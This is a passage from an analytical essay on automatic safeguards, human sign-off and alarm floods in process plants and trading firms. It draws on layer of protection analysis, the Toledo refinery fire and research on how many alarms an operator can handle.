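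The figure can also be far too optimistic. CEP warns that a poorly performing safeguard can easily fail about half the time, and that engineers should then no longer count it as an independent layer of protection. Operators usually perform this poorly because of a badly designed alarm system or an alarm flood. A trained operator may therefore be a proper safeguard when there are few alarms but not during a flood.

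### A worked example

Suppose that a cooling fault occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. If nothing stops it, a vessel bursts. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the automatic trip fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of accidents a year is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000 years. The other rows show what happens when one or both safeguards are weaker.

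| Situation | Operator fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards work as assumed | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm flood | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| No operator | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Trip switched off | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Trip switched off, alarm flood | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 years |

Automatic protection has the stronger numerical case because removing the operator makes accidents ten times as frequent, while removing the trip makes them a hundred times as frequent. A company could also make up for losing the operator by making the trip ten times more reliable, which would bring the rate back to 0.0001. It couldn't make up for losing the trip by training the operator, because no amount of training would justify assuming that an operator fails only 1 time in 1,000.

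Operators also reduce how often the trip has to act, a benefit the accident rate does not measure. When they deal with nine faults in ten, the trip has to act only once in a hundred years, rather than once in ten years without an operator. Every shutdown costs money and carries some danger.

All of these figures depend on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose that half of the trip's failures come from a faulty pressure sensor, and that the alarm uses the same sensor. In those cases the operator gets no alarm and can't respond. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 0.005 for the shared sensor, plus 0.005 × 0.1 for the trip's other failures, or 0.0055. The accident rate becomes 0.00055 a year, more than five times the original estimate, although neither safeguard has become less reliable. Simply multiplying the two probabilities would underestimate the risk, so engineers insist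 on separate sensors.

### A learned controller inside fixed limits

Fixed limits that can contain an operator's mistakes might also contain those of a learned controller, a program that has learned from data, or by trial and error, how to run a process. Even if engineers cannot explain each of its actions, they can restrict what it is able to do. For example, they can let it set a valve only between 20 and 60 per cent open, return the process to conventional control if a reading goes out of range, and give it no access to the trip.

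In early 2022, software from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days at a chemical plant that then belonged to JSR. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business, adopted the software for regular use in March 2023. Experienced staff had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional control couldn't manage the task. The software was trained through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and keeps those that score well. Operators no longer have to make those adjustments, but they still have to run the rest of the plant, respond to alarms and take over the column if the software fails to control it. They will have had less recent practice at controlling the column by hand than their predecessors.

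A good trip can make such a controller tolerable, but layer of protection analysis shows that the controller's quality still matters. Engineers would treat its mistakes as another source of faults that the operator and the trip have to catch, and wouldn't count the controller itself as a safeguard. If the controller raised the frequency of the cooling fault in the example from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, accidents would become three times as frequent with the same limits in place.

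Trading firms face a similar problem when a machine-learning model decides what a conventional algorithm should buy, because the model may change while the limits around it stay the same. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining the model, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change in behaviour. Most pre-trade controls check only the size, price and number of orders, so a model that steadily bought the wrong share in modest amounts could pass all five. Only a limit on positions or losses would eventually stop it.

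### People set the limits, and loosen them

Critics of this view reply that automatic limits only shift human error to the moments when someone sets a limit beforehand or raises it later. FINRA lists such errors in its guidance on the *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits at levels that made no sense for their business. Others left certain types of order out of their price controls, or let a trading platform choose the limits without the firm's involvement. Some raised a credit limit for the day without a proper procedure and didn't make sure it went back down. FINRA doesn't say how common each failing is. But the rule doesn't guarantee good limits, since it was already in force in August 2012, when faulty software at Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders.

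A person who sets a limit in advance can look at past trading, ask colleagues and try the limit out, none of which is possible in an emergency. They can also find mistakes in the limit before it does any harm. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends that firms test whether their hard blocks act when they should, and whether they would catch specific errors, such as a large order in a thinly traded share. Firms can check that temporary increases to limits expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to reverse them. They can also choose a substitute price for the controls to use when a data feed fails, such as the last sale or the previous day's close, instead of a default like the minus one in the Citigroup case.

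Automatic limits are effective only if someone is responsible for them. The FCA found that some firms had not clearly defined or recorded who owned the controls, and that some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. In such firms, a limit that acts correctly may still stay at the wrong level for years. Whether a second person's approval prevents bad changes to limits depends on how carefully that person reviews them.

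### Stops that nobody needed

The other main objection is that automatic safeguards sometimes act when nothing is wrong. If a pressure sensor fails and gives a high reading, the system will shut down a plant that is running normally. Restarting is expensive and, for many processes, riskier than steady running. A hard block can do similar harm by stopping a legitimate order and leaving the firm only partly hedged.

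Engineers can partly remedy this by using three sensors and tripping the plant only when at least two read high. If each sensor independently has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a falsely high reading during a given period, a system with one sensor would trip needlessly 1 time in 100. With three sensors, the chance that two or more are wrong together is about 3 × 0.01², or 3 in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to sensors that fail to detect a real rise in pressure, so the arrangement also reduces missed trips. It costs more, and it helps much less if a single fault, such as a blockage in a shared pipe, can affect all three sensors at once.

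Traders have no exact equivalent, because three copies of the same price limit would all give the same result. Firms can instead combine different kinds of check. FINRA suggests comparing an order with the share's latest price, its average daily volume and the number of shares on offer. A firm can also set a soft block at a lower threshold than the hard block, which lets a trader correct or explain an unusual order.

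The most harmful effect of needless trips is that staff may switch the protection off, as at the slurry plant that ran with its high-pressure interlock bypassed. If staff bypass the trip in the worked example for 1 per cent of the year, or less than four days, its average chance of failure rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and accidents become twice as frequent. If they bypass it for 10 per cent of the year, the accident rate is about 0.0011, slightly worse than if the plant had no operator. These figures assume that faults are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. That is optimistic, since staff often bypass a trip during start-up or maintenance, when the process is least steady.

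## The case that sign-off records blame more than it prevents harm

HSE advises plants to have someone authorise each bypass of a trip beforehand. This makes the plant safer only if the person signing sometimes refuses, or insists on a shorter bypass or a temporary safeguard. Sceptics think this seldom happens, and that the signature matters mostly after an accident, when it shows whom to blame.

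The case combines a psychologist's argument about automated plants, a study of who took the blame for well-known accidents, a critique of oversight laws and research on safety paperwork. No single author makes all of it. Much of the case is argument, and most of the evidence comes from aircraft, courts and building sites rather than trading desks.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that engineers who automate a plant because they distrust its operators end up relying on those operators for the hardest work. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs. Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong.

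Taking over requires skills that automation gives the operator no chance to practise. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a computer do the work, an experienced operator may have lost that skill. Operators who ran a plant by hand would also arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't get that time.

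People also struggle to watch for rare faults. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. One traditional remedy was to make operators write readings in a log, though people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Such a log shows little more than that someone was at the desk, and a sign-off can be equally weak evidence that anyone was paying attention.

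Bainbridge also thought that even an attentive supervisor could not make some checks. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and consider more factors, so nobody can check it as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the company had installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

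This last step is less convincing for trading. A trader can see that an algorithm is selling shares the client wanted to buy without recalculating its schedule. The paper reports no new experiments, and it doesn't conclude that plants should do without operators. Bainbridge recommended reliable automatic protection against failures that develop within seconds, and regular practice at the controls or on a simulator for slower ones. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators have fewer real faults to learn from.

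### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who barely controlled an automated system and couldn't have prevented its failure may still take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the supervisor protects the technology by making it seem faultless.

One of Elish's two main cases is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let more water drain away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. With no direct reading of the water level, the operators concluded there was too much water and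 switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission said the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, although it also called for better control-room design. Elish looks further back, to managers who had known for weeks about the trouble with the clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves, and to document the tests, in a way that cut corners to save time and money, so the test records were poor evidence that the valves were in the right position.

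Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The pilots needed to lower it. But by then the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, and the warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. Airbus had recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the part, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes.

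Elish traces this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then can't cope, only the pilot has officially failed. Soft blocks in trading allow similar reasoning. Once the warning has appeared, the firm can say that its control worked and that the trader made the decision, even if it was one of 711 warnings in a small window.

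Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated to technicians that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians couldn't see the fault, and partly because investigators had spent months studying the causes before the press reported the accidents.

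Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often the wrong person takes the blame. In both of her main cases, the operators did make matters worse. She also writes about public perceptions in the United States rather than legal liability. In the Citigroup case, both British regulators fined the firm and criticised its controls, which suggests an official investigation can look beyond the individual operator.

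### Oversight as permission to use a flawed system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research shows people can't provide the protection these policies promise. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule programs that estimate a defendant's risk, but usually for the worse. In one evaluation, however, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

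Green's larger complaint is that having a person in charge makes a bad algorithm seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should first ask whether it is good enough.

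Green also describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use the system bore more of the responsibility.

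Green says much of his analysis also applies outside government. Companies have similar incentives. A bank can point to its human approvers when a regulator asks whether its automation is safe, and a supplier can blame the customer's staff. A law that covers only fully automated decisions also encourages firms to add a token approver. ESMA has closed that loophole in trading by treating orders as algorithmic even if a trader approves each one.

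His evidence that people override algorithms badly is less relevant to control rooms. An operator who opens a cooling valve can watch the temperature fall, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released, so a bad decision can look like a good one. Many errors in plants and trading are also large enough to recognize without statistics, such as entering $444 billion. His evidence is more relevant to people who approve changes, because someone who signs off a wider price limit may learn nothing about its effects for years.

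Green wants public bodies to justify each algorithm in writing, show through experiments that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. Plant engineers already apply a version of the second requirement when they count an operator as a safeguard only under strict conditions.

### Paperwork that does not make work safer

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes safety work, which is activity done mainly to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Filling in a risk assessment is safety work, but it prevents injuries only if someone then does the job differently.

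Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mostly a performance. Companies find it extremely hard to show that they have prevented injuries, so they show that they have done safety work instead. This needn't be cynical, since a company has to convince others that it is doing enough for safety in order to operate. The argument explains how useless paperwork could survive, but it is theoretical and doesn't measure how much paperwork is useless.

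Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied safety staff in their own organisations for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. The staff concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety, and they often couldn't say what a task was for. Line managers' objectives took priority over the safety staff's advice. An approver in that position may be able to record an objection but not stop the work.

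In 2018 Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operational work safer. In *Safety clutter* (June 2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues tried to make the idea easier to apply, using three focus groups with experienced construction safety staff and short observational visits to 11 building sites. They concluded that a useful practice can become clutter if it is excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard for workers to use, while other practices have little value however well people carry them out. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) quotes a safety coordinator on an outdated policy: "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

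Unnecessary requirements build up because companies find it easier to add rules than to remove them. After a serious accident, they often introduce a blanket rule that also covers jobs without the risk that caused the accident. If the rule requires an approval, most of the new requests will be harmless, so reviewers are more likely to tire and approve requests without checking them carefully.

Some of this paperwork is also useful for assigning blame. On many sites, workers fill in a short card, often called a Take 5, to assess the risks before they start a task. Dunham's *Failing to check the box* lists five motives for the practice that are discussed in *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022): planning the work, making workers more careful, teaching them about hazards, collecting data and demonstrating due diligence. Workers can plan a job and look for hazards without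 a card, and Havinga said in Safeguard's interview *Jop Havinga* that people look for hazards with or without a Take 5 policy. But a company needs a written record to demonstrate due diligence. Dunham calls the cards "gotcha" cards because they make it easy to blame an injured worker.

This evidence doesn't show that removing sign-offs would be harmless. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries, and they warn that cutting too broadly could weaken useful protection. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, reviewed the "New View" of safety, a school of thought that includes Dekker's work, and found no published, peer-reviewed evidence on whether its ideas work in practice. A card that workers fill in about their own job is also a poor guide to what an independent approver might catch.

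### What liability and records can do

Defenders of sign-off reply that much of its benefit comes before anyone submits a request, because a manager who will have to answer for a failure has a reason to demand better controls. The American market access rule seems to depend on this incentive, since it requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year. A chief executive can pay for new software or close a trading desk, which a trader or shift operator can't do.

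Liability can also give managers a reason to produce more paperwork. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the responsible manager £1 million in penalties and lost earnings. The expected cost to the manager is £1,000 a year. A better control that halves the chance of an accident reduces that expected cost by £500 a year, but so does a file of signed forms that persuades investigators to treat the manager leniently enough to halve the £1 million loss. If the forms take less effort, a self-interested manager will start with those, and the accident will remain just as likely. The incentive improves if investigators test whether the controls worked and give little credit for a tidy file.

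Elish and Green both accept accountability. Elish considers it reasonable to hold people responsible, since machines can't answer to society in the same way, and Green wants to move responsibility from front-line staff to the leaders who choose the systems. They disagree with defenders of sign-off mostly about who should be liable. But neither measures whether a liable manager buys better controls, so this part of the reply rests on reasoning about incentives. Experiments on automation bias address the narrower question of whether people check more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions.

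The claim that records help investigators find causes has better support. In the Citigroup case, records let the FCA trace the problem beyond the trader's typing error to a price limit that staff had loosened two years earlier. With poorer records, the investigation might have stopped at the typing error. Good records can therefore keep the person closest to an error from taking all the blame. But automatic logs can provide much of this information, and a signature adds only who agreed and, if the approver writes it down, why. Fear of blame can also make workers less honest in what they record, because those who expect an employer to use a card against them have a reason to write whatever looks safest.

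### What each side predicts

Accident files alone can't show how much harm sign-off prevents, because they include approvals that preceded accidents but not the accidents that approvers prevented. A fair test requires counting the faulty requests that reached approvers and the share they stopped.

| What to look at | If sign-off mostly records blame | If sign-off prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests that careful approvers review | They stop few of them | They stop a substantial share |
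| An approver who becomes personally accountable | Writes more, but stops no more errors | Stops more errors |
| A company that drops an approval step | Accidents and losses stay about the same | Accidents or losses rise |
| An executive who becomes liable for controls | The files grow, but the controls don't change | Staff repair faulty trips and tighten loose limits |

The first row depends heavily on how carefully approvers work. If they approve requests without reading them, defenders of sign-off can say that the company should run the process properly. The sceptics' case is much stronger if approvers who have enough time, read each request and follow the procedure still miss most of the errors. The near misses at the energy trading firm can't show whether careful approvers miss most errors, because the sample left out errors that nobody caught.

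## How many alarms an operator can handle

Control systems log every alarm, so the load on a plant operator is easier to measure than the care an approver takes. That load grew when computers replaced wired panels. On an older panel each alarm had its own lamp and label, so designers had to choose which alarms deserved the space. Screens removed that constraint. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, describes designers who present all the available information because they believe more is better. An engineer can now add an alarm by typing in a limit. A plant with 2,000 sensors and four limits on each could have 8,000 alarms before anyone had decided what the operator should do about them.

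Designers also tend to set alarm limits for normal operation. When a large compressor stops, the pressures, flows and temperatures around it all leave their normal range, and each can set off its own alarm, although the operator has only one problem to solve. This may cause an alarm flood, a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them.

### The benchmark rates

The best-known guidance on alarm rates comes from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), which represents companies that own and run industrial plants. Its guide, often called EEMUA 191, first appeared in 1999, and the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The table shows the original rates for one operator, as adapted in Reising and Montgomery (2005), *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*. The guide had no labels for 2 to 5 alarms in steady running or 10 to 20 after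 an upset, so Reising and Montgomery added their own.

| Alarms in ten minutes | In steady running | Just after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely too demanding | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
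| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Operators will very likely stop using the alarm system |

According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the American standard, ISA-18.2, gives similar rates of one or two alarms every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. More than ten alarms in ten minutes usually counts as a flood. The standard recommends that a system spend less than about 1 per cent of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. EEMUA's current edition also cites an international standard, IEC 62682, on the life cycle of an alarm system.

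EEMUA based its guide largely on a survey of chemical and power plants that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for HSE and reported in *Alarming performance* (1998). Operators in the survey received an average of about five alarms every ten minutes, but the survey did not measure how many they could have handled, so the recommended rates rested on judgement.

Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004), whose work Reising and Montgomery summarise, later provided some support for EEMUA's limit for an upset. They used videos of operators dealing with upsets in simulator training to time each kind of response, and estimated that an alarm took 49 seconds on average. Earlier research on mental workload suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time available. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes, which matches EEMUA's limit.

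Few plants keep to that limit. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles, each covering the part of a plant that one operator normally runs. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes over all conditions, and about a third averaged less than one. But every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. Two consoles never went above 20, but they may have had no serious upset during the study. Companies tended to send data from their better consoles, so the typical plant was probably worse.

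The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher figures, from the software company Matrikon. It puts the average in power generation at 2,000 alarms a day, against a recommended 144, and the peak at 350 in ten minutes. These figures are rough, since 2,000 a day is about 14 every ten minutes, but the same table gives the ten-minute average as eight.

### Four accidents

Operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 may have received 50 to 300 alarms a minute. Stanton and colleagues mention the accident as an example of such rates, but elsewhere they give the same range for nuclear incidents in general, and their source is a personal communication. Even with fewer alarms, the operators would still have lacked a direct reading of the water level, so the alarms were not the main cause of the accident.

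At Milford Haven in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, so liquid kept building up behind it. The number of alarms made this harder to discover, but the false reading and the decision to keep the plant running were separate failures. HSE's recommendations, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, were that plants should limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and that their safety should not ultimately depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

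The explosions at the Longford gas plant in Australia in September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to the Energy Institute, operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or only two or three every ten minutes, and routinely ignored them. It also reports 8,500 alarms during "one incident", which it doesn't identify as the explosions. At the stated 12 alarms a minute, that incident would have lasted nearly 12 hours. The immediate cause of the explosions was a heat exchanger that had become brittle with cold and broke when staff restarted the flow of hot oil. Ignored alarms may have let the problem develop, but staff also needed to know that warming the metal was dangerous.

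The most fully documented alarm flood occurred at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the day in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). A leak that morning had shut down part of the refinery. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., a console normally run by one person recorded 3,712 alarms. After 7 a.m., the alarm rate fell below the flood threshold in only two ten-minute periods.

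At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve that sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower that was handling only vapour at the time. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, in the colour for high priority. Nobody in the control room radioed the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm for a higher level. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. Two of the workers outside, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining the drum as fast as they could, as the control room had asked, when they released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46, and both brothers were killed.

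The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes warned of high flow into the drum from the part of the plant that the naphtha was coming from. At one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04. An operator had also temporarily hidden the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower.

The CSB attributed the accident to the opening of the drum and named the alarm flood as one of five contributing factors. The others included weak protection against overflow and the failure to shut the unit down. The evidence that alarms contributed is stronger here than in the other three accidents, because the log shows late and missing responses and one operator told investigators of "feeling very overwhelmed". Staff could also have diagnosed the problem, since they had reduced the flow through the same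 valve during a similar overflow in 2019. But an automatic device that prevented the overflow would have protected the brothers even if nobody had worked out the cause.

Monthly averages gave little warning. The console averaged 9.5 alarms an hour the day before the accident, close to BP's target, and 254.5 on the day itself. CSB points out that ISA-18.2 allows floods for 1 per cent of the time, or 7.2 hours a month, all of which could fall on one operator's shift. CSB asked the standard's publisher to add targets for the length and peak of each flood. The refinery, now under another owner, analyses its floods daily and monthly, according to CSB's *Board Action Report*.

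### How long an alarm takes

The most direct experiments on whether ten alarms in ten minutes is the right limit took place at Louisiana State University. In the first, described in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, more than 30 students used a pipeline simulator they had been trained on to handle 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in each ten-minute period. They were no slower at ten alarms than at one, but significantly slower at 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the drop in performance between ten and 20 severe. A journal article of the same title (2015) recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute.

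In the second experiment, described in Buddaraju (2011), *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, 25 working pipeline and refinery operators ran a simulated pipeline for an hour at a time. They received 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes, and their response times differed significantly between the two highest rates. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, according to *Chemical Processing*. A queue formed at the highest rate because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 780 seconds to handle, and ten minutes is only 600. An operator who took them one at a time would finish about 23 every ten minutes and have about 40 waiting after an hour.

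The operators spent less time on minor alarms to leave more for important ones, so they answered high- and medium-priority alarms about equally fast. When they took part of the students' test, they did no better than the students at 10 alarms but were about twice as fast at 20. A manager who watched only quiet shifts could therefore wrongly conclude that experience made no difference.

The engineers who ran the programme consider the EEMUA and ISA rates conservative. That conclusion depends on the task, because the operators in the simulation only had to answer alarms. Stanton and colleagues tested an even easier task, in which 45 volunteers, none of them control-room staff, sorted messages on a scrolling list into targets and others, and judged rotated shapes in their spare moments. The volunteers detected targets equally well at one message every four seconds (150 in ten minutes) and one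 every eight seconds, but less well at one every second.

| What people had to do with each alarm | Pace that the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Read it and sort it | One every 4 seconds or slower |
| Respond to it on a simulated pipeline, with no other duties | One every 20 to 25 seconds |
| Respond to it during a simulated plant upset | One every 60 seconds, allowing for rest |

A single limit can't fit all three tasks. Pipeline companies have some reason to accept more than ten alarms in ten minutes from a simple system, but an operator who must also diagnose a fault, call colleagues and adjust valves by hand may struggle with fewer. The summaries of the pipeline experiments focus on speed, although the researchers also measured accuracy. A quick wrong response may do more harm than a slow correct one. The disagreement hardly matters for Toledo, where alarms peaked at 281 in ten minutes,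 more than nine times the rate at which the professionals' queue formed.

### Alarms that nobody believes

Operators can also miss alarms that they have plenty of time to answer. At Longford, alarms normally arrived at well below the rate of a flood, but people still ignored them. Stanton and colleagues cite a study of a fertiliser plant where operators acted on only 7 per cent of alarms. When so few alarms lead to action, operators are likely to develop alarm fatigue.

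Even a good sensor can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a system checks a pump every minute, detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the checks when the pump is fine. If the pump is faulty in 1 check out of 1,000, then 100,000 checks will include 100 with a fault and 99,900 without one. The system will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of the alarms will be real, so an operator who ignores every alarm will usually be right.

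Overload and learned disregard need different remedies. A second operator or a slower process would reduce overload but wouldn't make the alarms more believable. Repairing a faulty sensor would, even in a plant whose alarm rates already meet every benchmark. The two problems can also make each other worse. In a petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85 per cent of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. Alarms like these take up operators' time during an upset, and between upsets operators learn from them that the alarm list isn't worth reading.

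The Toledo log doesn't show why the flow alarm that sounded 22 times in a minute went unanswered. Operators may have had no time to think about it, or they may have thought an alarm repeating that often came from a faulty instrument.

### How a plant rationalises its alarms

In alarm rationalisation, engineers and operators review a plant's alarms and decide which to keep, change or remove. Many sites start with the few alarms that sound most often, which the industry calls worst actors, because fixing them prevents the most alarms for the least effort.

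The team then decides whether each alarm is needed by asking what the operator should do when it sounds, what happens if nobody does it, and how long the operator has to act. If the operator has nothing to do, or would only pass the message to another department, the signal isn't an alarm, and the plant can record it elsewhere. The team also removes duplicates, such as three alarms that all mean the same pump has stopped.

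Each remaining alarm gets a priority based on how serious the consequences would be and how soon they would follow. EEMUA recommends making about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. The Energy Institute gives the actual proportions as 25, 40 and 35 per cent. If a third of all alarms are high priority, the label does little to help an operator decide which to answer first.

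The team then adjusts the settings to stop alarms from repeating needlessly. Suppose an alarm sounds when a tank is 80 per cent full, and ripples make the reading waver between 79.9 and 80.1. Without a deadband or a delay, the alarm will sound again with every ripple. A deadband of two percentage points prevents it from sounding again until the level has dropped below 78. A delay has a similar effect by requiring the reading to stay above 80 for, say, ten seconds before the alarm sounds. It also makes every genuine alarm ten seconds late, so the team has to check that the operator would still have time to respond.

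These measures deal mainly with everyday nuisance alarms. For alarm floods, engineers use suppression, in which the system automatically hides certain alarms under conditions they define in advance. If a compressor has shut down, for example, the operator doesn't need an alarm for low flow through it. The Toledo refinery owner's 2023 policy allows suppression only where hiding the alarm can't lead to a hazard.

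With shelving, the operator chooses to hide a particular alarm for a limited time because he or she already knows about it. At Toledo, alarms could be shelved for up to 12 hours. The system didn't allow this for every alarm, but it did for the two that would have shown the tower filling with naphtha. CSB noted that the refinery already used priorities, shelving and some suppression, and concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable by removing repeated alarms. Six alarms produced 47 per cent of the total in the last 75 minutes.

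### Whether fewer alarms mean less harm

Rationalisation reduces how often alarms sound. Reising and Montgomery describe one site where the average rate fell to roughly 6 per cent of its original level over about three years. The site meanwhile configured more alarms, adding nearly 20 per cent during the review and about another 15 per cent later, mostly for new equipment. The number of configured alarms is therefore a poor guide to how often they will sound. Another site cut its average rate by about 75 per cent in six months but still had floods after major upsets. The petrochemical plant with the nine bad alarms removed a quarter of its alarms and lowered its average rate by 26 per cent, from ten to about seven every ten minutes, which was still far above the benchmark.

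These reports come mostly from companies describing their own successes, and they give counts of alarms, not of accidents, spills or unplanned shutdowns. Stanton and colleagues object to this measure, arguing that a lower "head count" of alarms is a success only if operators then diagnose faults faster or control the plant better. They also argue that removing alarms can make things worse by depriving operators of information. An experienced operator may use an alarm that calls for no action to see which way a disturbance is spreading.

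Stanton and colleagues rely mainly on a 1989 experiment by Sanquist and Fujita, in which a new display showed operators 80 per cent fewer alarms. The operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. But the new display also introduced colour coding, which may have caused the difference. In their own experiment, Stanton and colleagues found that people detected targets equally well whether these made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the messages. They infer from this that removing irrelevant alarms doesn't help. With only five people in each group, however, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Removing irrelevant alarms in a real plant also makes alarms arrive more slowly, and they found in the same experiment that a very fast rate harmed performance. The participants didn't have to diagnose anything, so the experiment didn't test whether operators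 need the information in the alarms that are removed.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) came closer to a fair test. Six two-person crews of nuclear operators each completed 16 trials on a full simulator in Norway. The researchers varied the display and the amount of filtering separately, with filters that removed about 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms. The operators preferred the strongest filtering and couldn't name any important information that it had removed, which counts against the fear that filters hide what operators need to know. They still wanted to be able to call up the hidden alarms on another screen. Their performance hardly changed, and every crew handled every disturbance with or without the filters, apparently because the control room gave them many other ways to find out what was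 happening.

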